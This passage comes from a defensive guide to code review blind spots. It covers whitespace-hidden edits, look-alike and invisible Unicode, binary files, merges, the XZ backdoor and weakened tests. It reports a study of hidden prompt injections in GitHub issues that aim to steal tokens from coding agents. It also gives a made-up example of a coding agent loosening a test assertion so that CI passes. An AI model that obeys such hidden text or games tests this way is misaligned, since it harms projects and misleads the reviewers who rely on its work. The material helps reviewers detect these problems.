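npm diff --diff=parcel-status@2.4.1 --diff=parcel-status@2.5.0
```

It compares what the registry will deliver, not what is in the package's repository, so for axios it would have shown the added line. The reader would then have had to open `plain-crypto-js` as well. It is important to do this before installing anything, because the axios malware replaced its own manifest with a harmless one after it ran. United Nations University's *When trust becomes a weapon* warns that inspecting the installed folder afterwards wouldn't have revealed the attack.

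A package that is new to the project has no earlier version to compare against, so a reviewer would have to read all 5,200 lines of `tiny-xml`. Hardly any team can do that for every upgrade. A more realistic rule is to read the new packages that have an install script and ask whether the project needs the others. One Go developer in the lockfile study questioned the need for a package when a collaborator added it to use a single file. He suggested copying the file into the project instead, which would also show its code in the diff.

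## Which edits are invisible even when the changed line is on screen?

A reviewer can look at a changed line and still miss the edit because the old and new versions look the same. The diff view may be set to ignore whitespace, or the versions may differ only in characters that fonts draw alike or don't draw at all.

### What Git's whitespace options ignore

Programmers often re-indent code, and a diff full of re-indented lines makes the edits that matter hard to find. Git therefore has options to ignore some whitespace (spaces, tabs and line endings). `-b` ignores whitespace at the end of a line and treats any run of spaces or tabs elsewhere as equal to any other run. `-w` compares lines as if they contained no whitespace. `--ignore-blank-lines` ignores added or removed empty lines but compares everything else exactly.

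| Edit | `-b` | `-w` | `--ignore-blank-lines` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces added at the end of a line | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| Tab replaced by spaces | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| Indentation cut from eight spaces to four | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| Indentation cut from four spaces to none | Shown | Hidden | Shown |
| `rm -r build/cache` becomes `rm -r build /cache` | Shown | Hidden | Shown |
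| Empty line added | Shown | Shown | Hidden |

Adding a space to `rm -r build/cache` turns it into `rm -r build /cache`, which deletes all of `build` and the separate folder `/cache` instead of just the `cache` folder inside `build`. `git diff -w` ignores whitespace, so it can hide a serious mistake like this even in a language where indentation has no meaning. Empty lines rarely matter, except inside multi-line text such as an email body.

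GitHub's "Hide whitespace" setting works like `-w`, and GitLab and Bitbucket have similar settings. They affect only the display, so a merge still includes the hidden edits.

### A statement moves out of an `if` block

In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to a condition. Suppose the online shop has a function that emails a receipt and dispatches the goods once a customer has paid, and a pull request makes this change:

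```diff
 def confirm(order):
     if order.paid:
         email_receipt(order)
-        dispatch(order)
+    dispatch(order)
```

Changing only the indentation of `dispatch(order)` made the shop dispatch all orders instead of only paid ones. The edit is fairly easy to spot in an ordinary diff, but `git diff -w` prints nothing because it ignores all whitespace. `-b` also hides the edit because it ignores changes in the amount of whitespace, and both versions of the line start with at least one space.

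The `-w` diff is more misleading if the author also edits the line above, because it then displays a hunk in which `dispatch(order)` appears as an unchanged line at its new indentation. A careful reader might wonder why the shop dispatches unpaid orders, but would probably assume that the code already did so before the edit.

GitHub's review page occasionally displays indentation incorrectly. davep (2026), in *GitHub PR reviews broken*, describes reviewing a pull request that seemed to remove all the indentation from the code. He was about to request changes when he refreshed the page and the indentation came back. He saw the same fault on several machines, always in Safari.

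### YAML, Makefiles and shell scripts

YAML, a common format for settings, also uses indentation to group things:

```yaml
refunds:
  limit: 100
  needs_approval: true
```

If the last line loses its two-space indent, `needs_approval` becomes a separate setting and no longer applies to refunds. A program that looks for it under `refunds` may use a default value without reporting an error. The `-w` option hides this edit. The `-b` option shows it, but would hide the same edit one level deeper, where the line would still have some indentation.

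A Makefile, which lists the commands for building a project, normally needs a tab before each command. If an editor replaces the tab with spaces, the build usually stops with an error. But the same change to a line like `VERSION=2` causes no error, and turns a shell command that affects only that line into a variable setting for the whole Makefile.

Changing a shell script's line endings can break it without making any line look different. Unix systems end a line with one character (a line feed), and Windows puts a carriage return before it. If somebody saves a script with Windows endings, Linux treats the carriage return after `#!/bin/sh` as part of the program's name and can't find that program, so the script fails to run. An ordinary diff marks every line as changed, although none looks different. A reviewer who faces 300 such lines has good reason to hide whitespace changes, which removes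 the lines from the diff. A project can prevent the problem with the rule `*.sh text eol=lf` in `.gitattributes`, which makes Git use Unix endings for shell scripts.

### When is it sensible to hide whitespace?

Hiding whitespace is very useful in languages that mark blocks with braces, such as Java and JavaScript. If someone puts 200 lines inside a new condition, the ordinary diff has about 400 coloured lines, and the `-w` diff has the two that matter. It can help in Python too, as long as the reviewer reads the files a second time with whitespace visible. These commands show which files need that second reading:

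```sh
git diff --numstat origin/main...origin/new-client
git diff -w --numstat origin/main...origin/new-client
```

If a file has lower counts in the second list, or is missing from it, then `-w` is hiding something in that file.

Git's `-w` flag doesn't help when a formatter splits a long line, because Git still compares line by line. In *Unicode tricks in pull requests*, Müller (2023) reformatted a long condition and changed one operator in it. GitHub and GitLab couldn't match the old line with the new ones, while Bitbucket's word-based mode made the changed operator easy to see. Müller suggests running the formatter on the old code and comparing the result with the submitted version. This works best when the author commits the reformatting separately.

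### Git compares bytes and people compare shapes

Unicode, a standard that covers nearly all writing systems, gives each character a number called a code point, such as U+0061 for the Latin letter a. An encoding such as UTF-8 turns code points into the bytes stored in a file, and a font supplies a glyph, the shape on the screen, for each character. A reviewer sees only the glyphs, not the bytes that Git compares.

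A change of encoding can be hard to see. Microsoft's *How various git diff viewers represent file encoding changes in pull requests* (2024) describes two tests. One converted a file containing a pound sign from an older Windows encoding to UTF-8, and the other added a byte-order mark, an invisible character at the start of a file that some programs use to recognise the encoding.

| | Encoding changed | Byte-order mark added |
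|---|---|---|
| Git in a terminal | Old byte, then £ | Looks like an added space |
| GitHub | Replacement symbol, then £ | Line marked, no visible difference |
| Azure DevOps | "Only in whitespace", then no change | "Only in whitespace", then no change |
| Visual Studio | "0 changes" | "0 changes" |

When the test file also had an ordinary text edit, Azure DevOps showed that edit but not the encoding change. One reader replied that the site sometimes shows the old and new encodings above the file, so the result may not hold everywhere. Encoding changes are usually accidental, but they can garble every accented letter in a program's messages.

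### Look-alike, invisible and reordered characters

Homoglyphs, such as the Cyrillic e in the shop's `fee`, have different code points but the same or nearly the same glyph. *Data interference* (2025) defines them to include characters that are merely very similar, and a careful reader might catch some of those. But readers can't see the difference when a font uses one drawing for both characters. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden marks in text, found that fonts do this mainly across the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek alphabets, so the problem affects most code, which is written in Latin letters.

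The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Technical Standard 55, 2024) gives an example of a C function that appears to fill a whole table with zeros but only clears the diagonal, because one of its two counters has a Cyrillic name that looks like the Latin i. Such mistakes can be innocent, as when someone who switches between Russian and English keyboards types one letter of a name in the wrong alphabet and then can't see why the program won't compile. A tool can detect the problem by comparing code points.

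Some characters have no visible form. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and 130 had no visible effect. Other software may display some of them. Invisible characters also exist outside those two categories, so a filter that covers only control and format characters will miss some.

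Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* describes a campaign called Glassworm that compromised at least 151 repositories between 3 and 9 March 2026. The malicious code looked like blank space to a reviewer. The article calls the characters "Private Use", but the ranges it gives are variation selectors, which normally adjust how the preceding character looks. The hidden text couldn't run on its own, so the attacker also needed a short visible decoder that passed it to `eval()`, which is worth searching for. The surrounding edits were plausible version bumps and small clean-ups, and the security company Aikido suspects that a language model wrote them.

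Other control characters change the order in which text appears. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and Unicode has rules and invisible characters for mixing them with left-to-right text. In code, these can make a line appear to do something it doesn't. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, a Rust statement appears to shift a number's bits to the right but actually shifts them to the left. An editor that displays the control characters exposes this. Syntax colouring can also help when live code looks like part of a comment, because code and comments normally have different colours.

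Line endings can cause a similar problem. If an editor starts a new line at a character that the compiler doesn't count as a line ending, the compiler can treat a safety check as part of a comment even though it appears on the line below. Syntax colouring doesn't reveal this, because the editor colours the text using the same line breaks it displays.

### The curl pull request

curl is a program for transferring data to and from web addresses, and many other programs use its code. In *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025), its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a demonstration by a contributor, James Fuller. Fuller submitted a pull request that cleaned up a set of scripts. Among the other edits, he replaced one letter of a URL with a look-alike. None of the human reviewers mentioned it, and none of the CI jobs caught it. The team found out when Fuller told them in a presentation.

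Stenberg then made a similar edit on GitHub, replacing a Latin g with an Armenian letter that looks the same. GitHub marked a difference, but nobody could see what it was. Since GitHub's *Supercharged Diff One-Liners* (2008), the site has highlighted the changed part of a line, which makes most one-letter edits easy to find, but not those where both letters have the same shape.

Stenberg also points out that a competent attacker would make the swap alongside a real and expected fix. The reviewer would have an explanation for the coloured line and no reason to look further. In a URL, one wrong letter can send a program to a server that somebody else controls.

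heise online's *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* presented the case as a new scam, although Fuller was only making a point. A single demonstration says little about how often such edits get through.

curl's solution was a CI job that checks every file in the repository for non-ASCII characters. ASCII is the old set of 128 characters that covers unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. The job allows a short list of other characters and exempts certain files, and it fails if it finds anything else. The team first went through the test files and replaced non-ASCII characters with escape sequences, which are codes made of ordinary characters. Some of the originals had got there by mistake.

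### Which sites warn the reviewer?

GitHub added its first warning in October 2021, after researchers published a reordering attack called Trojan Source (security flaw CVE-2021-42574). GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* says that a message now appears on files containing such text, and recommends opening them in an editor that shows hidden characters.

When Müller tested the main code-hosting sites in December 2023, GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all flagged reordered text. GitHub explained the attack and let the reader switch between the reordered text and the actual character order. Bitbucket replaced the control character with its code point. GitLab added a single symbol that a reader could easily mistake for a missing character in the font. None of the sites flagged homoglyphs or invisible characters. Müller's company makes a competing review tool, but he published his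 test files, so anyone can repeat the test.

In May 2025, shortly before Stenberg's post, GitHub added a warning for hidden Unicode text. The announcement mentions AI as a particular concern because a model may act on characters that a person never sees, for instance in the instruction files that coding agents follow. The warning didn't solve Stenberg's problem, since homoglyphs are visible characters.

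On the day Stenberg published his post, GitHub told him that it had raised the matter internally as a security issue and was working on a fix. It is unclear whether the fix has shipped. A copy of the post from August 2026 still describes the fix as in progress, but Stenberg last edited the text on the day he published it. In floofloof's thread on the forum Lemmy, one user wrote that GitHub now seemed to warn about ambiguous characters. That is weak evidence, and the user may have been thinking of the warning for hidden text. Until a team has tested GitHub's current behavior, it is safest to assume that GitHub will mark the line as changed without showing why.

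Some smaller tools warn about homoglyphs. Gitea labelled an edit like Stenberg's as containing "ambiguous Unicode characters". After Stenberg's post, OneDev user daniel-developer requested the same feature in *Detecting malicious unicode in merge requests (OD-2434)*, and the developers closed the request as fixed. Review Board flags characters from other alphabets that resemble Latin ones, though its developers admit that some ordinary comments and strings will trigger the warning.

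### What the Unicode standard recommends, and what a ban costs

The Unicode Consortium wants editors and review tools to order the text within each name, number, string and comment separately, then put these pieces side by side. That way, Hebrew words in a string can't change the apparent order of the code around them. Visual Studio and recent versions of Visual Studio Code already do almost exactly this. The Consortium also recommends an option to display invisible characters without cancelling their effect on the text. It doesn't expect any of this in terminals or emailed patches, so it suggests that projects run a tool that adjusts the code so it reads correctly as plain text.

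The Unicode Consortium calls it "ill-advised" to highlight single characters just because they look like ASCII ones (homoglyphs). A file with Russian text would be full of highlights, and Russian programmers, who are the most likely to type a letter in the wrong alphabet by accident, would turn the highlighting off.

Comparing whole names works better. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the latest version of the standard for this, gives a method for computing a "skeleton" of each name, in which characters that look alike become the same. The tool warns when two different names in a project have the same skeleton. It would flag the shop's two versions of `fee` and ignore most ordinary Russian names. The Rust compiler already makes this comparison within each package.

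The Consortium also recommends checking for mixed alphabets, but only within a single part of a name, because a Russian programmer might reasonably choose a name like `HTTPЗапрос` ("HTTP request"), where the change of alphabet is obvious. This check can't replace the skeleton comparison because it misses names that look English but are written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

Both checks are for names in code, so they probably wouldn't have caught Fuller's edit, which was in a URL. A review site could do better than a compiler because it has both versions of the line. It should warn, in any language, when a removed word and an added word have different code points but the same skeleton. Normal edits to Russian or Arabic text would seldom trigger this warning.

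curl could afford a near-total ban because almost all of its files were plain ASCII already. A project with Persian text can't do the same. The invisible zero-width non-joiner is part of normal Persian spelling, and removing it from the word for "update" produces the name Behrooz. The Consortium also opposes banning the controls that set text direction, since Arabic and Hebrew sometimes need them to display correctly. Escape sequences aren't a good substitute either. In one of the Consortium's examples, a string says in Arabic that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google, and using escapes for the direction controls makes the source code appear to say the opposite.

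A reasonable compromise is to apply the strict rule to program files and URLs, and leave translations and documentation alone. A reviewer can also list every added line that contains a non-ASCII character:

```sh
git diff origin/main...origin/new-client |
  LC_ALL=C grep -aP '^\+.*[^\x00-\x7F]'
```

This needs GNU `grep`. In a mostly English project, the list will be short enough to check by hand. It won't include look-alikes within ASCII, such as l and 1, but most programming fonts draw those differently.

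### Hidden text outside the diff

The description and comments of a pull request can contain hidden text too. People write them in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and GitHub doesn't display anything between `<!--` and `-->`. This is called an HTML comment. An AI agent that reads the pull request usually receives the raw text, including the part that people can't see. (If a pull request adds an HTML comment to a file, the normal diff does display it.)

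Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text. After they removed the routine markers that bots leave, 3.4% of the items still contained some. Most of it was notes to human editors, disabled text or markers for other tools. For example, many projects' pull request templates contain hidden advice on how to fill them in.

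The researchers used two AI models to look for text aimed at AI agents, discarded text that came from templates, and checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They confirmed that 2,281 were aimed at AI agents, or about one in 2,100 of the items with hidden text. Only 43 of these were attacks. The manual check was needed because the models had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, and only 32 of those were. The true total may be higher, since nobody checked the items that the models did not flag.

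All 2,281 cases used HTML comments, but only because the researchers searched issues, pull requests and comments for nothing else. Better evidence comes from two million README files (projects' introductory pages), which they searched for four hiding techniques. HTML comments made up about 90% of the hidden passages. Of the 107 projects whose README had hidden text for AI agents, 105 used HTML comments and only one used invisible Unicode. Invisible characters appeared in 0.09% of READMEs, nearly always for good reasons such as emoji or Persian and Arabic spelling. This suggests a warning for every invisible character would mostly flag legitimate text.

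Two thirds of the confirmed findings were messages from projects to their own agents, for instance to stop two agents from taking the same task. Others set the language of an automated reviewer or told contributors' agents to leave a section for a human to complete. One pull request to pandas-stubs contained a full plan for an agent, labelled as invisible to human reviewers. The plan was harmless, but a person and an agent could review the same pull request after reading different descriptions.

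Thirty-nine of the attacks were in issues and four were in pull requests. The most common aim was to steal passwords or access tokens from the project's own agent. Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers had removed the HTML comments. Anyone who runs such an agent can remove them too, although this also deletes the messages that a project leaves for its own agents. A human reviewer can read the raw description of, say, pull request 42 with GitHub's command-line program:

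```sh
gh pr view 42 --json body --jq .body
```

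## What does a diff show when the change is not made of lines of text?

A project may contain images, fonts, databases and compiled programs, which have no lines to compare. Some changes, such as a new name or permission, leave a file's contents alone. A diff shows most of these changes as a short notice, which is easy to scroll past even when the change greatly affects what the program does.

### How does Git decide that a file is binary?

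Git checks a file's contents rather than its name to decide whether it is binary. In the test, which is in Git's source file *xdiff-interface.c*, Git looks for a NUL (a byte with the value zero) in the first 8,000 bytes and treats the file as binary if it finds one. Ordinary text has no NULs, and most image and program formats have one near the start. Git also treats extremely large files as binary.

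The test is fast but sometimes wrong. UTF-16, an encoding that some Windows programs use, puts a NUL next to every unaccented English letter, so Git treats such text as binary. Other tools may classify a file differently. In libgit2, a library that other programs use to work with Git repositories, *git_blob_is_binary* also uses the ratio of printable to unprintable characters.

Suppose the online shop keeps its delivery zones in a small database file, and somebody changes the price for one zone. The diff looks like this:

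```
diff --git a/zones.db b/zones.db
index 5e1f0a2..c47d913 100644
Binary files a/zones.db and b/zones.db differ
```

The reader learns only that the two versions aren't identical. The notice would be the same even if the author had set every price to zero. `git diff --stat` adds the old and new sizes, but a database often stays the same size after an edit.

### A text file that displays as binary

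A rule in `.gitattributes` can override the test:

```
payments.py    -diff
```

`git diff` now prints "Binary files differ" for `payments.py`, although Python runs the file as before. The `binary` attribute has the same effect. Such rules are useful for PostScript files, many of which are technically text but produce what Git's documentation calls "noisy and meaningless diffs".

Some review sites may not follow these rules. A user on GitLab's forum reported in *How can I hide files in Merge Request Diffs?* that several forms of the rule had no effect on the merge request page. This is only one complaint, so it is weak evidence about how GitLab works today.

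In a terminal, Git normally takes the rules from whichever version of the project is checked out, so a reviewer who checks out the proposed branch also gets its rules. This command lists every changed file that Git treats as binary, for whatever reason:

```sh
git diff --numstat origin/main...origin/new-client | awk '$1 == "-"'
```

It works because Git prints a dash instead of a line count for binary files. If a `.py` or `.js` file is in the list, `git diff --text` will show its changes as normal lines. Without `--text`, `git log -G`, which looks for changed lines that match a pattern, also skips binary files, and the earlier search for non-ASCII characters would miss them too.

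### Permissions, renames, links and pointers

Git records whether a file is executable, meaning that the system may run it as a program. If someone changes only that, the diff has no hunks:

```
diff --git a/tasks/clean.sh b/tasks/clean.sh
old mode 100644
new mode 100755
```

The last three digits are the file's permissions, and 755 means it is executable. A server that runs every executable file in `tasks` will now run this one. The reverse change often happens by accident, and the script then usually fails with a "permission denied" error.

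A pure rename doesn't change any lines either:

```
diff --git a/docs/deploy.yml b/.github/workflows/deploy.yml
similarity index 100%
rename from docs/deploy.yml
rename to .github/workflows/deploy.yml
```

In `docs`, this file was an example for people to read. GitHub's CI service runs the files in `.github/workflows`, so moving the example there could cause it to deploy the shop. Git rounds the similarity figure down and reports 100% only for identical files. A file with one changed line in 10,000 therefore gets 99%, and the diff includes that line.

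A symbolic link is a small file that stands in for another file. Git stores the path of the other file as the link's contents, so a changed link looks like an ordinary edit:

```diff
diff --git a/settings.yml b/settings.yml
index 3f2a1bc..8d9e0f4 120000
--- a/settings.yml
+++ b/settings.yml
@@ -1 +1 @@
-config/test.yml
\ No newline at end of file
+config/live.yml
\ No newline at end of file
```

Mode 120000 marks the file as a symbolic link. The shop will now read all its settings from `live.yml`, but those settings don't appear in the diff because nobody edited them. A link can also point outside the project, so a build that packages every file it finds might include a private file from the build server.

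Git copes badly with very large files, so many projects use Git LFS (Large File Storage). It keeps the files on a separate server and puts a three-line text pointer in the repository. If the shop stores a model that predicts delivery times this way, replacing the model produces this hunk:

```diff
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 version https://git-lfs.github.com/spec/v1
-oid sha256:4d7a21...
+oid sha256:9c03fe...
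 size 132735104
```

The model may now predict quite different times. The checksum identifies the new file exactly, but finding out how it behaves requires downloading and testing it. On a machine without Git LFS, the program gets the pointer instead of the model and will probably fail.

A submodule is a folder whose contents come from another Git repository. The main project records only which commit to use:

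```diff
diff --git a/lib/tracker b/lib/tracker
index 4c1d2e3..9a8b7c6 160000
--- a/lib/tracker
+++ b/lib/tracker
@@ -1 +1 @@
-Subproject commit 4c1d2e3...
+Subproject commit 9a8b7c6...
```

These two lines can replace all the code in `lib/tracker`. The reviewer can't tell from the identifiers whether the new commit is later or earlier than the old one, and people sometimes restore an old version by accident. `git diff --submodule=log` lists the commits in between, and `--submodule=diff` shows the code changes if the reviewer has downloaded the submodule. The `.gitmodules` file contains the other repository's address, so an edit there also needs attention.

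In July 2025, GitHub's *Pull request “Files changed” public preview experience* still listed submodule changes as a gap in the redesigned review page. Three weeks later, GitHub's *Pull request files changed public preview experience* (2025) announced that the page lists the changes a submodule update brings in and lets readers review them individually. Most reviewers should therefore no longer have to rely on only two identifiers.

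`git diff --summary` lists renames, permission changes, and new and deleted files. It omits links, LFS pointers and submodules when only their values have changed. `git diff --raw` prints the mode of every changed file, so links (120000) and submodules (160000) are easy to find.

### Merge commits

A merge commit joins two branches, so it has two parents and Git has to compare three versions. By default, `git log -p` prints the diff of every commit in the history except merges. Git developer Jeff King (2020) acknowledges in *doc/git-log* that this can be surprising, and explains that computing merge diffs for a whole history takes a lot of computation. `git show`, which usually prints a single commit, does print a diff for merges.

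Git's combined diff for a merge commit lists only files that differ from every parent. This sensibly leaves out files that came unchanged from one branch, but it also leaves out a file when someone resolves a conflict by keeping one branch's version and discarding the other's.

In the shop's delivery function, a colleague changes `>` to `>=` on the main branch, because orders of exactly 50 were supposed to get free delivery. A coding agent raises the fee from 5 to 6 on a branch that started before this fix. When the agent merges main into its branch, Git reports a conflict because the two edits are on neighbouring lines. The agent resolves it by keeping its own lines.

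| Version of `shop.py` | Fee | Free delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Where the branches split | 5 | Above 50 |
| Main, with the fix | 5 | From 50 |
| Agent's branch | 6 | Above 50 |
| Correct merge | 6 | From 50 |
| Agent's merge | 6 | Above 50 |

The agent's merge is identical to the agent's branch, so `git show` leaves `shop.py` out of the combined diff.

The pull request page does show the loss. Since the merge, the last commit the branch shares with main is the one containing the fix, so the page displays this:

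```diff
 def shipping(total):
-    fee = 5
-    if total >= 50:
+    fee = 6
+    if total > 50:
         fee = 0
     return fee
```

A reviewer can catch the mistake here, but it looks like part of the agent's planned change to the fee. These lines don't show that the second edit undoes a colleague's work from last week. A reviewer who approved the pull request before the merge, or who reads it one commit at a time, could easily miss the mistake.

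If a maintainer merges the branch on their own computer and makes the same mistake there, the pull request page doesn't show the loss. The resolution is in a commit on main that was never part of the agent's branch. The pull request still compares that branch with the point where it split from main, so it shows only the fee going from 5 to 6. It is therefore safer to resolve conflicts on the proposed branch and then review the diff again.

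The bug can also be hard to trace later. Git's *Merge branch 'jk/log-fp-implies-m'* explains that, by default, merges don't match `git log -S`, which programmers use to find the commit that added or removed a piece of text. A search for the missing `>=` would therefore find the commit that added it but not the merge that dropped it.

Git has a better view for this purpose. With `--remerge-diff`, it repeats the merge automatically, conflicts included, and compares the result with what the author committed. Git's *show, log*, which introduced the option, also mentions that people may use a merge "to hide other random changes". This command checks every merge on the proposed branch:

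```sh
git log --merges --remerge-diff origin/main..origin/new-client
```

For the agent's merge, the hunk would be:

```diff
@@ -1,10 +1,5 @@
 def shipping(total):
-<<<<<<< 1f2e3d4 (Raise the delivery fee)
     fee = 6
     if total > 50:
-=======
-    fee = 5
-    if total >= 50:
->>>>>>> 9c8b7a6 (Free delivery from 50)
         fee = 0
     return fee
```

The discarded lines are in the lower half, next to the title of the commit they came from. The option works only for merges of two branches, as nearly all merges are. For merges already on main, `git log -p --first-parent` shows everything each one changed there.

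### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. In March 2024, developer Andres Freund noticed that logins over ssh, the standard program for controlling another computer remotely, were using too much processing time on his Debian test systems. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

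Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that most of the malicious material was in the Git repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that triggered it was in the release archives that the project published for others to build from, but not in the repository.

Reviewers could not have checked the test files by reading them, because a diff of the commit that added them would have contained only notices about binary files. A compression project also has good reason to keep some strange and even damaged files, since it has to test how the program handles them. But a reviewer could have asked which tests used the new files, and in version 5.6.0 none did.

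The extra line in the archives was text, but it didn't appear in any commit in the repository. It was also missing from the "source code" archives that GitHub seems to generate directly from the repository.

Review also depends on trusting the people who commit code. Freund thought the committer was probably involved, because they had discussed "fixes" for errors the backdoor caused. Few Linux distributions had adopted the two versions by then, and most of those only in pre-releases.

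### Turning binary files into text

Git can run a converter on both versions of a binary file and compare the results. For the shop's database, a project would add the rule `*.db diff=sqlite` to `.gitattributes`, and each reviewer would run this command once:

```sh
git config diff.sqlite.textconv 'echo .dump | sqlite3'
```

`git diff` then shows the changed price as one removed and one added line. The converter is worth setting up for databases, spreadsheets and word-processor documents that change often. It won't help someone who only reads the review page, because each person sets it up in their own Git settings.

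The conversion can also leave out the part that changed. In one of Git's examples, the converter extracts a photo's metadata, such as the date and camera model. If somebody replaces the picture but keeps the metadata, the converted versions are the same. A visual comparison is better for images, and GitHub's redesigned page can show the two versions side by side or overlaid. It can also display SVG drawings as pictures or as source. The source is worth checking because an SVG file can contain a script that isn't visible in the picture.

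None of this would have exposed the XZ test files, because a converter for compressed files can't extract much from a file that is supposed to be damaged.

### Comparing a release with its repository

Anyone can unpack a release archive and compare it with the tagged version in Git. For an invented project called `parcel-tools`, the commands are:

```sh
mkdir from-git from-release
git archive v2.5.0 | tar -x -C from-git
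tar -xf parcel-tools-2.5.0.tar.gz -C from-release --strip-components=1
diff -r from-git from-release
```

If the project publishes its source unchanged, the last command should print nothing. Many C projects also put generated build scripts in their archives, and the comparison then reports thousands of lines that have innocent explanations. XZ's extra line was in a build file of this sort, so a quick look might well have missed it. The reader would have had to generate the same files independently and compare those too. (`git archive` also leaves out any file that `.gitattributes` marks `export-ignore`, so a short list of missing files isn't suspicious in itself.)

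It is simpler to build the software from the tagged commit and ignore the uploaded archive. This requires the tools that generate the build scripts, but it uses files that other people could review.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets the same file, byte for byte. Several people can then build a program independently and compare their checksums with the published copy's. If one doesn't match, somebody has tampered with a copy or the builds weren't really the same. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove the same kinds of variation that cause problems in generated files.

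The best check for a compiled file in a repository is to have CI rebuild it and compare the bytes. A match doesn't establish that the source is safe.

For XZ, the result would have depended on where the build started. Two people who built the same Debian package from the malicious archive could have got identical copies of the backdoor and concluded that nothing was wrong. Trying to reproduce the archive itself from the tagged commit would have revealed the extra line. Someone who compiled the malicious archive on an ordinary desktop might have got a clean library, because the backdoor activated only during Debian or RPM package builds on one type of processor. Freund suspected that the packaging condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

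### Keeping binaries out of the repository

The simplest remedy is to commit fewer binary files. CI can compile libraries from source, and a short script can generate much of the test data. If a compression project needs a damaged file, the script can create a valid one and change a particular byte, so the reviewer has ten readable lines to check.

This isn't always possible. A file that crashed the program for a real user is valuable as a test because nobody would have thought to write it, and a shop needs its product photos. Moving such files to Git LFS makes the repository smaller, but the reviewer then sees only a checksum. If a binary file has to stay, the pull request should at least explain where it came from and which part of the program or tests uses it, and the reviewer should check that the part named does use it.

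## Why are deleted or weakened tests easy to miss?

A diff shows every line removed from a test file, but the removal is easy to overlook when there is a green tick beside it. If a pull request breaks the shop's delivery function and leaves the test alone, CI fails and people look for the reason. If the pull request also removes the test, no test is left to catch the error, so CI passes. A green tick only means that the tests that ran have passed, and people naturally assume that they were the same tests as last week.

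Reviewers also seem to pay less attention to test files. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini et al., 2018) analysed more than 300,000 code reviews and found that reviewers were nearly twice as likely to comment on production code as on test files in the same review. The study predates coding agents, and reviewers may comment less on tests partly because they find less to object to in them.

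### Forms of test weakening

Suppose the shop has two tests for its delivery charge, which is 5 for orders up to 50 and nothing above that:

```python
def test_small_order():
    assert shipping(20) == 5

def test_large_order():
    assert shipping(80) == 0
```

If the first test starts to fail, an author has at least six ways to make CI pass without fixing the program. The right-hand column gives the result from pytest, a common Python test runner.

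| What the author does | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the test | Removes `test_small_order` | 1 passed |
| Skips it | Adds `@pytest.mark.skip` above it | 1 passed, 1 skipped |
| Loosens the assertion | Changes `== 5` to `is not None` | 2 passed |
| Uses a stand-in for the tested part | Makes `shipping` return a fixed 5 during the test | 2 passed |
| Accepts new expected output | Re-records a file of expected charges | 2 passed |
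| Narrows which tests run | Renames the test to `small_order`, which pytest ignores | 1 passed |

These counts are in the CI log, which few people open when the tick is green.

Some of these edits produce no red lines at all. A skip marker is one added line, and in a long test the assertion it disables may be outside the hunk. In Jest, a popular test runner for JavaScript, adding `.only` to one test stops all the others in that file from running. Python has a subtler trap. If someone adds a second function called `test_small_order` lower in the same file, it replaces the first one, and the diff shows only a new test. (Linters, which look for likely mistakes in code, can warn about the duplicate name.)

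Tests often need stand-ins, usually called mocks, to avoid actions such as charging a real credit card. Mocks are a problem when they replace the code that the test is supposed to check.

Bulk acceptance mostly affects snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a stored copy. One command can re-record every stored copy after a deliberate change, such as a new page footer. If 199 of 200 files changed because of the footer and one because of a bug, the command also saves the buggy output as the new stored copy. The reviewer then has to find the bug among hundreds of similar hunks, possibly in files that GitHub has collapsed.

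An edit to the CI settings can also stop tests from running without touching a test file.

### From an exact value to "is not null"

Suppose a coding agent tidies up the delivery function and drops a digit:

```diff
-    if total > 50:
+    if total > 5:
```

An order of 20 now ships free, and `test_small_order` fails with the message `assert 0 == 5`. The agent then edits the test:

```diff
 def test_small_order():
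-    assert shipping(20) == 5
+    assert shipping(20) is not None
```

`None` is Python's name for a missing value, which other languages call null. CI runs the tests again and prints:

```
2 passed in 0.01s
```

The faulty function returns 0, which is not `None`, so the test passes. The two edits look suspicious side by side, but in a large pull request they may be hundreds of lines apart. Checking that a function returns something looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't know why the line changed.

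The two edits may also be in separate pull requests. If the first loosens the assertion and the second breaks the threshold a month later, the second diff contains no test changes.

### Why coverage stays the same

Many projects track line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Line coverage doesn't detect the loosened assertion, because `shipping(20)` runs the same lines whether or not anything checks the result. Even deleting `test_small_order` would leave coverage at 100%, because testing the order of 80 still runs every line of the function.

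Mutation testing does detect the loss. A tool makes small deliberate faults in the program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty version. If no test fails, the tests can't detect that fault. For the original delivery function, five such faults give these results:

| Deliberate fault | With the exact assertion | With the loosened one |
|---|---|---|
| `fee = 5` becomes `fee = 6` | Caught | Missed |
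| `if total > 50` becomes `if True` | Caught | Missed |
| `fee = 0` becomes `fee = 1` | Caught | Caught |
| `return fee` becomes `return None` | Caught | Caught |
| `>` becomes `>=` | Missed | Missed |

The shop's tests caught four of the five faults before the edit and two after it. They missed the fault in the last row both times because neither test uses an order of exactly 50.

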